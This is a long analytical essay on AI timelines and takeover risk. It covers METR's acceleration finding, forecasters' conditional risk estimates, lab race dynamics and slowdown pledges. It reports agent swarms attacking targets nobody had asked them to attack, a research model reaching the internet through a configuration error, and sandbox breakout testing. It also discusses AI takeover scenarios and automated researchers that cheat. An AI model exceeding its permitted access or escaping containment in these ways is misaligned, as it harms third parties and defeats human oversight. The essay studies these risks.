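Much of the conflict arises because the numbers measure different things. Companies train models most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and tests consist largely of such problems. Real work has unclear goals, unwritten standards and a history that the AI doesn't know. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models already beat people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most tasks. People will therefore underestimate test scores if they judge by how useful AI seems, and overestimate its usefulness if they judge by test scores.

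Tests can also understate progress, because scores can't rise much once models get nearly everything right. METR notes that improvement in AI's math scores has barely accelerated, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

An AI can also speed up research without working alone for long. People at Anthropic told METR that the gains come mostly from AI assisting people, and even at OpenAI people had to step in on more than half of the successful longer tasks. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of making an idea work, and a researcher has it try ten different ideas overnight. If the chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will work. Each task is beyond the AI's 80% horizon, but the researcher will probably have a result by morning, provided that the good one is easy to recognise. So Naam's 16 minutes and METR's doubling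 could both be right, and AI's current inability to do long tasks unaided is only modest evidence against an acceleration.

Revenue is a third measure of progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, looks at the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, which suggests customers were finding AI increasingly useful. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does. For example, if Anthropic started with a fifth of the two companies' combined revenue and OpenAI grew 3.5-fold a year, the total would grow 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

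### Which kind of progress matters for safety

The answer depends on the danger. Naam's data show how reliably AI does ordinary work, so they are the better guide for job losses and most accidents, where slow diffusion gives people time to respond.

Attackers need much less reliability. Someone looking for a way into a computer network can try again after each failure. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed 92% of the time. Rodriguez mentions that in 2026 Mythos found thousands of serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Test scores are a better warning of this kind of misuse than an 80% success rate on office tasks. Forecasters have tended to underestimate those scores.

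The risk of losing control of AI depends most on how fast AI research is moving inside the companies. METR tried to measure this directly, while Naam's task lengths measure one thing that contributes to it, so METR's figure deserves more weight. But that figure covers one company, whose closest rival reports much less acceleration, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. If AI takes longer than expected to transform offices and hospitals, that would not mean loss of control is further away.

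Uneven progress could be worse for safety than fast progress in every area. If AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, it may speed up capability research more than alignment research, as Chen and colleagues feared.

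## How much of the pessimism would go if the pace had been overestimated?

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have badly overestimated how soon AI will do long, difficult work alone. If he is right, people whose fears depend on speed have some reason to relax. How much depends on how dangerous they think AI would be if it came later. Few of them put a number on that danger, though it can sometimes be roughly inferred.

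### The sum over arrival dates

A forecaster can estimate overall risk by taking the risk if powerful AI arrives in each period, weighting it by the chance that it arrives then, and adding up the results. The table below uses invented numbers for two forecasters who agree on the risk for each period and disagree only about when powerful AI will arrive.

| Powerful AI arrives | Conditional risk | Fast forecaster's chance of arrival | Slow forecaster's chance of arrival |
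|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 2030–2040 | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| After 2040 | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall risk** | | **32.5%** | **17.5%** |

The fast forecaster's total is 24 + 7.5 + 1 = 32.5%, and the slow forecaster's is 4 + 7.5 + 6 = 17.5%. If the fast forecaster accepts the slower dates, their estimate falls by 15 points, a little under half. Further news about dates alone could not bring it below 10%, because this forecaster would put the risk at 10% even if AI were certain to arrive after 2040.

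How much of the pessimism would go depends on how steeply the conditional risks fall as the arrival date gets later. If they were 40%, 38% and 36%, the two totals would be 39% and 37%, so accepting the slower dates would remove only two percentage points. Someone with these numbers expects AI to come soon and go badly, but would be nearly as worried about AI arriving in 2060.

Two more forecasters might have the same dates but a tenth of the original conditional risks, giving totals of 3.25% and 1.75%. Correcting the dates again removes just under half of the larger figure, but that is only 1.5 percentage points. The worried forecaster who expects slow progress still puts the risk at 17.5%, more than five times the estimate of the unworried one who expects fast progress. The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration were much further apart, with implied conditional risks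 of roughly 0.13% and 23%. Agreeing about the pace would have left most of that gap in place.

### What forecasters said in 2022

In *Forecasting thread*, Eli Lifland (elifland, 2022) asked people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for these conditional risks. Lifland, who now forecasts for the AI Futures Project, knew of no earlier survey that had asked for them. He named five periods in which AGI might arrive and asked how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe in each case. His own answers, which he called exploratory, follow.

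| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

They add up to an overall risk of about 50%. If Lifland had become certain that AGI would not arrive until after 2060, his estimate would have fallen only to 45%, so even a very large error about the pace would account for at most about five percentage points of his estimate.

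He explained the slope by describing three ways humanity might succeed. He gave a 10% chance that alignment would turn out fairly easy, in which case timelines hardly matter. He gave 20% to success through hard technical work, probably with weaker AI systems helping to align stronger ones. Extra years would help most here, but he wasn't sure how much, since a later arrival might also mean less time working with strong systems. He gave a final 20% to technical work that succeeds only because governments and companies slow down, leaving time to study systems that are useful but not yet too frightening. He wasn't sure longer timelines would help with that at all, because they would probably bring more warning accidents, but by then the leading developers might not care about alignment.

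Among these forecasters, the estimated risk depended much more on who was answering than on when AGI arrived. For AGI before 2025, other people's estimates ranged from 3% to at least 70%. Lifland's own estimate changed by only 20 percentage points over the whole range of dates.

The thread was a small poll of volunteers on two forums, and at least one person accidentally voted twice because both forums fed the same poll. One participant asked which definition of AGI to use. Another asked whether the question assumed that misaligned AGI always leads to catastrophe, and Lifland replied that the first misaligned AGI might not be enough to cause one. The thread also predates ChatGPT, and Lifland's 9% chance of AGI before 2030 is far from what he believes now. The slope is still informative because it shows how much one careful forecaster, before the recent alarm, thought more time would reduce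 the risk.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a newer conditional forecast by 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, then estimate how likely progress would be to speed up more than threefold and what would happen to society. This design can distinguish between people who expect the same breakthrough but disagree about its consequences. The organisers would also have to ask about a breakthrough in, say, 2037 to find out how much a later date would change the forecasts.

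### Learning the date and changing it

Holding AI back by treaty from 2029 until after 2040 would not necessarily cut the risk from 40% to 10%, as the first table might suggest. The arrival date is also evidence about what kind of technology AGI is. If AGI comes early, it was probably easy to build, and a technology that is easy to build may also improve suddenly and spread to many developers. A treaty would delay AGI without making it any harder to build, so those dangers could remain.

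The difference can be large. Suppose that AGI is either easy or hard to build, with these risks:

| | Arrives early | Arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | 45% | 35% |
| AGI is hard to build | 15% | 5% |

In both rows, extra time lowers the risk by 10 points. Suppose that nine in ten early arrivals are of the easy kind, but only two in ten late ones are. The risk is then 42% if AGI arrives early and 11% if it arrives late. A forecaster who expected an early arrival, then learns that AGI will come late without any deliberate delay, should therefore lower their estimate by 31 points. A treaty that delays an AGI that would otherwise have come early lowers the risk by only 10 points. Evidence that the pace was overestimated can therefore remove much of the pessimism, even if deliberately slowing AI down would reduce the risk much less.

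Daniel Kokotajlo ran into the opposite complication when he answered Lifland's question. He had often said that humanity would probably be fine if Cotra and Christiano, who then expected AGI much later than he did, were right about timelines. Yet his risk estimates for late arrival came out higher than he had expected. Because he expected AGI soon, imagining that it arrived in 2042 partly meant imagining that something strange had delayed it. In his example, a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban, which lasts 15 years until North Korea builds AGI. By then AI would be cheap to make, and a large compute overhang would make the takeoff faster. That world is more dangerous than one in which AGI arrives in 2042 simply because building it took that long.

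This affects how his late-arrival figures can be used. A forecaster might put the risk at 20% in an ordinary slow world and 70% in a strange one. If AGI arrives in 2042, they think there is a 60% chance that the world was ordinary and a 40% chance that it was strange, so their risk estimate for that arrival date is 40%. But if they learn that progress has been slow for ordinary reasons, the relevant figure is 20%. Using 40% in the sum would understate how much their pessimism should fall. Kokotajlo wrote that with Cotra's timelines his overall estimate of doom would be below 50%, though he was very unsure of his figures for late arrival.

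News about speed often changes the conditional risks as well as the dates. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was evidence for an earlier arrival and for a faster takeoff once AGI is close. Suppose a forecaster uses the first table's conditional risks and gives AGI a 30%, 40% and 30% chance of arriving in the three periods, for an overall risk of 25%. After the news, they adopt the fast forecaster's dates, which raises the overall risk to 32.5%. Because the takeoff now looks faster, they also raise the risk if AGI arrives before 2030 from 40% to 50%, which brings the overall risk to 38.5%.

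If it then turned out that Anthropic's speed-up came from spending, with little help from AI, this forecaster would have reason to reverse both changes and return to 25%. If instead a chip shortage delayed AGI while AI kept speeding up research, the forecaster would restore the original dates but keep the higher early risk, which gives an estimate of 28%. So two corrections that imply the same arrival date can reduce pessimism by different amounts.

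### Four people in November 2026

METR's report of 5 November was bad news about the speed of AI progress for people worried about AI, several of whom had stated their views shortly before. Comparing those statements with their later ones gives some idea of how much their pessimism depends on pace.

Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi quotes him as saying he is "very worried" that people could lose control of the future in the next three to twelve months. Readers asked what losing control meant. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said that some people use such language as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

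Lifland's 2022 answers show how expecting AGI sooner can multiply someone's fear of the next few years while changing their view of the long-run risk much less. His answers imply a chance of only about 5% that AGI would arrive before 2030 and cause a catastrophe. If he had kept the same conditional risks but put an 80% chance on AGI arriving in 2025–2030, and the rest on the following decade, that figure would have been 48%. His estimate of the overall risk would have risen only from 50% to 59%. He may have changed the conditional risks since, so this is an illustration and not an estimate of his present views.

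Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median date for AGI was 2027 from 2022 until January 2025, then moved to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 by that August. In August 2026 he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After METR's report he, like Lifland and colleagues, thought it would probably come in 2027, and he said he was "scared, sad, and angry". The milestones differ slightly, but the new evidence returned his forecast roughly to where it had been two years earlier.

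In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within thirty years at 10–20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Both figures could be true if most of the thirty-year risk falls in the first ten years, so he may now expect the danger sooner without thinking it larger overall.

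In an interview that newspapers published the day before METR's report, Hinton said he was not a doomer. He expected an AI "Chernobyl" that year or the next, such as a worldwide power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system, but thought people would recover and world leaders would finally take notice. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) adds that he still saw a bright future as possible, but thought humanity might have been better off without AI.

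A week later Hinton was more frightened. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that he had attended Christiano's lectures in Toronto and found it terrifying that Christiano thought a takeover could happen within 18 months. He planned to tell a group of government leaders this on Friday 13 November, and that day he joined a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) adds that, when responding to Christiano's warning, he recalled saying earlier that AI might surpass human intelligence within ten years. However, he was passing on Christiano's estimate and does not seem to have replaced his own percentage.

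### Christiano's figures

Christiano gave the most numbers, and newspapers often quoted them without the conditions he attached. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens on Earth, which doesn't have to mean that everyone dies.

| When he gave it | Event | Within | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | None reported | 15% |
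| November | Superintelligence | 1 year | Nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 |
| November | AI takeover | 1 year | None; his overall estimate | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | AI takeover | 1 year | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| November | AI takeover | 3 years | Laboratories build as fast as they can | Something like a coin flip |

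Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, gives three years as the window for Christiano's 50% estimate. That figure is not directly comparable with the 15% he gave two months earlier, because it assumes that laboratories hurry as much as they can. His overall estimate of 10% for the next year is a better comparison. Spread evenly, 15% over three years is about 5% a year, so the 10% is about twice as high. This comparison assumes that his September estimate allowed for the same precautions, and that he meant roughly the same thing by "losing control" and "takeover".

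Christiano's figures also imply a risk of takeover given superintelligence. If a takeover in the next year requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 1 in 3 chance of arriving in that year at full speed, then a takeover risk above 10% implies a risk above 30% once superintelligence exists. Suppose his takeover estimate is 15%, which implies 45% given superintelligence. If he then learned that superintelligence had only a 1 in 10 chance of arriving that year, his one-year estimate would fall to 4.5%. Most of his fear for that year would go, but the 45% would still apply whenever superintelligence arrived, unless people had reduced the risk in the meantime.

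In his case, the laboratories could use extra time to fix their security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his view that this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. If superintelligence is a year away, the laboratories could finish only just in time even if they started at once, whereas with five years they could start much later. This part of his pessimism therefore depends on pace, provided that the laboratories use the time. More time could also improve risk assessment and governance, which he complained in Patel's interview were too immature for anyone to notice a takeoff going wrong. His doubt that any known method would let people control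 a superintelligence might last much longer.

METR's report was only part of what changed his mind, so an error in its analysis would not remove all of his reasons for expecting fast progress. He also pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. According to BetaKit (2026), he argued that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly, since it is messier and needs more computing power but gets far more investment.

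These reactions are not independent. Hinton was responding largely to Christiano. Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's paper, was partly responding to Christiano too, and writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström 2026) that the interview reinforced a change in his views that recent events had already begun. Christiano and Lifland both relied partly on METR. If METR is wrong, several of these people have been wrong for the same reason, and a correction would reassure them all at once.

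### If the November evidence turned out to be wrong

Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who was convinced by his own check of METR's result, has since changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's report is evidence only about AI automating AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. They think that step needs data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect, and the report has no evidence against that. A reader could therefore accept METR's figure and still have little reason to expect superintelligence in 2027.

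He also thinks AI's share of the speed-up is smaller than METR does. His earlier explanation needed researchers to be about seven times as fast with AI. He calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts its staff would accept that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full effect of AI must be larger, and he too expects it to be somewhat higher.

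Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people change their forecasts so asymmetrically, but a large jump after bad news can be rational. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%, sees a 4% chance of a report like METR's within three months, and would move to 60% if it appeared. If it does not appear, they should fall to about 18.3%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. Rare bad news should therefore cause large jumps, with small declines in the uneventful months between. It would suggest bias if forecasters never made the small declines, but Kokotajlo did move his dates later in 2025, by almost three years at the median.

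Zvi thinks the recent moves towards shorter timelines are in the right direction, and that people should have made many of them months earlier. He gives somewhat less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but worries that some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks it is clearly a mistake to give it no meaningful chance.

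If METR's finding turned out to be entirely wrong, a great deal of pessimism would remain, judging by what the same people believed before it. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, and Hinton thought 10% for extinction within a decade was not unreasonable. Losing the November evidence would remove much of their fear for the next year, but much less of their fear for the next decade.

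More of the pessimism would go only if people learned that AI had been much further away all along, for example that AGI would not arrive before the 2040s. Even then, the risk would be 45–50% by Lifland's 2022 numbers. Christiano has said less about such a late arrival, but his worries about security suggest that his estimate would fall further, since several decades would be ample time to fix the security problems.

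### Kokotajlo and Erdil

The debate that Patel published on 27 November between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind mixes a disagreement about the speed of AI progress with one about what AI systems will be like. Patel introduced it by asking why Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him by saying that he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He claimed that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AI systems will be in charge.

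Erdil and Kokotajlo's main disagreement about speed is over the chance of a long feedback loop in AI research within three years, which Erdil puts at 10–20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn, will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, he forecasts that in 2027 there will be AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and AI that can control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed.

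They agreed more than Patel had expected. Both think an intelligence explosion is likely enough that the world needs a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. They agree on this despite differing by 30 or 40 percentage points on the probability of a feedback loop, because even Erdil's figure is high for an event of that size.

The other disagreement is about how AI systems that far outnumber and outthink people will treat them. A better forecast of when such systems will arrive would not settle it. The two men discussed whether the systems would be like descendants or like invaders, whether they would care about humans by default, and whether they would become less nice as they grew more powerful. Present AI systems mostly seem fairly nice, and the two men differ about how much evidence that gives about later ones. Someone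 who thinks of AI systems as humanity's descendants may also be less troubled by their running the world, which is partly a question of values.

If today's AI systems treat people well, that is better evidence about later systems when progress is slow. If AI improves gradually, people can check each generation and notice if it begins to treat them worse. If ten years of progress happen in six months, the final systems may have little in common with those people have tested. Misalignment might also slow AI research, because a laboratory gets less usable work from automated researchers that cheat or pursue their own goals. Dangerous systems might therefore be slower to improve, though undetected cheating would not slow the laboratory until later.

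A last calculation separates the disagreement about how likely a feedback loop is from the disagreement about how dangerous it would be. The chances it uses for a feedback loop within three years, 55% and 15%, are in line with what Kokotajlo and Erdil said. The chances of losing control if the loop happens, 70% and 20%, are invented.

| Chance of losing control if the loop happens | Loop has a 55% chance | Loop has a 15% chance |
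|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 3% |

Someone in the top left corner could reach about 11% by accepting either the slower forecast or the friendlier view of AI, so over three years the two disagreements matter about equally. But both men expect AI to automate nearly all work eventually. If each put the chance of that by the end of the century at 95%, and extra years changed nothing else, their risks would be 66.5% and 19%, and none of the difference would come from speed.

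## What do expectations of speed do to behaviour?

A belief about the speed of AI can change how dangerous AI is, even if the belief is wrong. A company that expects a rival to build superintelligence next year may hurry to get there first, or it may hold back its own models out of fear. People did both in 2026. ETV Bharat points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in the same weeks that METR found Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

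### How expecting speed can start a race

Suppose two companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the outcome depends on which of them finishes first. One company cares only about avoiding catastrophe, and trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. It puts the risk from its own system at 10% if it works carefully and 20% if it hurries, and the risk from the rival's system at 20% and 40%. If both work at the same pace, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one hurries, it has a 90% chance of finishing first. These invented numbers give the following chances of catastrophe, as the first company sees them.

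| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 15% | 37% |
| **Company hurries** | 20% | 30% |

The company should be careful if its rival is, and hurry otherwise. Hurrying looks safer unless the company is at least 58% sure that its rival will be careful.

Now suppose superintelligence is decades away. Hurrying this year gives only a small advantage, so say that a company that hurries alone finishes first 55% of the time. If the company is careful while its rival hurries, the risk is 26.5%, which is less than the 30% if both hurry, so the company should be careful whatever the rival does. Believing that superintelligence is close can therefore make a safety-minded company race, even if the belief is false.

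Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by hurrying whatever the other does. The comparison fits companies that want the profits of finishing first as well as safety. A company that cared only about safety would have an easier problem, because it would have enough reason to slow down if it had good evidence that its rival was being cautious.

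Anthropic's rules have depended on what its rivals do. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, says a later pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. This is how the company in the table would behave if it doubted its rivals' caution. But commercial pressure would produce the same behaviour, so these changes are weak evidence about the effect of expected speed.

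In September, President Trump gave a competitive reason for refusing to slow down, saying that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that he also called the industry's warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. Someone who thinks that hurrying adds no danger has no safety reason to be careful, even if China is being careful. Better evidence of Chinese restraint might therefore not change Trump's mind.

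His former AI adviser David Sacks replied that companies frightened by their own unreleased models were free to slow down without anyone's permission. They are free to do so, but a company that slows down alone may end up in the top right corner of the table.

### How expecting speed can prompt caution

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter that starts from the same expectation, citing the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

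The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of pacing AI, but they do not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause now. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI. He compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on agreeing to slow down.

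In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind that September. The first was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident during a cybersecurity test in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

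He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models are far more informative, and he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, inside each leading company
- common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries
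- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments

Even this call for caution is partly competitive. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

OpenAI has paused training more in response to incidents than because of forecasts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, and Axios quotes him as saying that AI development might need pacing while society adapts. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

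OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore used the pause for safety work, though 11 days is very little time.

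### What has come of the calls to slow down

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

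Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But it is only about an eighth of the shorter delay he had hoped for in September. Smaller experiments have also continued and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). However, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to security, monitoring and other safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following. These moves may matter more than the delay, since they also increase safety work in every later month.

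Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and will decide for itself when the work is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, and it kept releasing commercial models. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, so the delay doesn't seem to have worried investors, but index funds had to buy the shares that day and the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

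In the table's terms, a delay that rivals can't verify does little to make them careful. OpenAI complained of this problem on the same day, saying that its September pause had carried a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

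OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The company suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would reach the thresholds sooner if progress were faster, so the limits wouldn't depend on anyone forecasting the pace correctly.

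Embedded evaluators were supposed to supply the missing evidence, and both companies have begun to let them in. But Mowshowitz finds that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also thinks that Anthropic's effort to lead the field makes its rivals race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that a leading company speeds up the field, although it can also pull others towards better safety practices. He now wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed.

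The White House has taken two small steps. It has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its accord with AI companies encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators. Neither slows AI development. By early December, the calls for caution had produced short delays, a good deal of security work and some outside scrutiny, but had not stopped the race.

### Which arrival date should safety workers plan for?

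People who work on AI safety also have to act on a forecast. A researcher with one career can't prepare equally well for AGI in 2027 and in 2045. The earlier estimates of how good the future would be on different timelines come from Forethought's rough note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note separates how likely each date is from how much good a given strategy would do if that date were right, which it calls *leverage*. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

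The usual argument for planning for 2027 is that each person's work matters more, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, and that there is more takeover risk to remove. Safety researchers also have close ties to today's leading companies, and might have much less influence over a government project, or over a Chinese company that had taken the lead.

On the other hand, a later takeoff gives people more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's staff and donors, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. A later takeoff would probably also be slower, which could give donors a long period to pay for AI systems that can do research about as well as humans. But governments and other donors would also spend more by then, so an extra contribution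 might achieve less.

Forethought then adds a step that it thinks people neglect. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the last term by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on AI not having taken over and on the earlier rows having gone well.

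| Probability (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can strike bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
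| **Value of the future** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

Both find the future most valuable if automation comes in 2035. The note attributes the lower value with automation in 2027 mainly to concentrated power, and the lower value with automation in 2045 mainly to the growing influence of authoritarian governments.

The numbers are fragile. The first two rows make the 2035 future only about 4–6% better than the 2027 one. Nearly all the advantage comes from the last two rows, where Mia calls her own numbers "illegible guesses". There also seems to be an arithmetic error, since Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14. Correcting it leaves the order unchanged but makes her 2035 future about 75% better than her 2045 one, instead of 93%. Forethought adds that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put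 2027 first.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy workers who can start at once may well be able to do that, and so should focus on short timelines. It thinks donors probably can't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in a year or two, so they should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, plan for the 2045 world, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover there.

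Researchers also have to weight leverage by how likely each date is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher could remove two units of risk in the 2027 world and one in the 2035 world, and that the 2035 future is 1.4 times as valuable as the 2027 one. Multiplying risk removed by value gives a leverage of 2 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035. If the researcher gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2035 a 40% chance, the weighted figures are 0.4 and 0.56, so the later date deserves more of their effort despite its lower leverage.

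The dates people choose to work on may also depend on how dangerous they think AI is overall. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may see much of the remaining danger in early arrivals, and so focus on those. The slow forecaster in the previous section gave AI only a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, but that period accounted for 4 of their 17.5 percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly be fatal might sensibly work on later dates instead, when success is still possible.

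### Plans that survive a wrong date

One argument for doing short-timeline work first is that it has *option value*. People can still turn to longer plans if 2027 passes without AGI, but they can't go back and do the urgent work if AGI arrives that year.

It applies less well to work that has to start now to produce results later. Forethought's examples are recruiting students, supporting candidates for junior political offices and building an AI safety field in China. The choice also depends on a person's position. People inside AI companies have more reason to plan for 2027 than school pupils do, even if both groups agree about the forecast.

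Money is different, because donors can invest what they don't spend. One model treats all safety donors as a single fund that sets its spending once a decade. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Any money left over is still useful if AGI is safe, but worthless if AGI kills everyone.

| Median date for AGI | Best spending |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of the fund a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
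| About 2050 | Up to 3% a year, at the peak |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the ceiling of 5% a year is surprisingly low. That ceiling depends on how much donors value the leftover money. In an earlier version of the model, leftover money had no value, and the recommended spending each decade was far higher, in some cases the whole fund.

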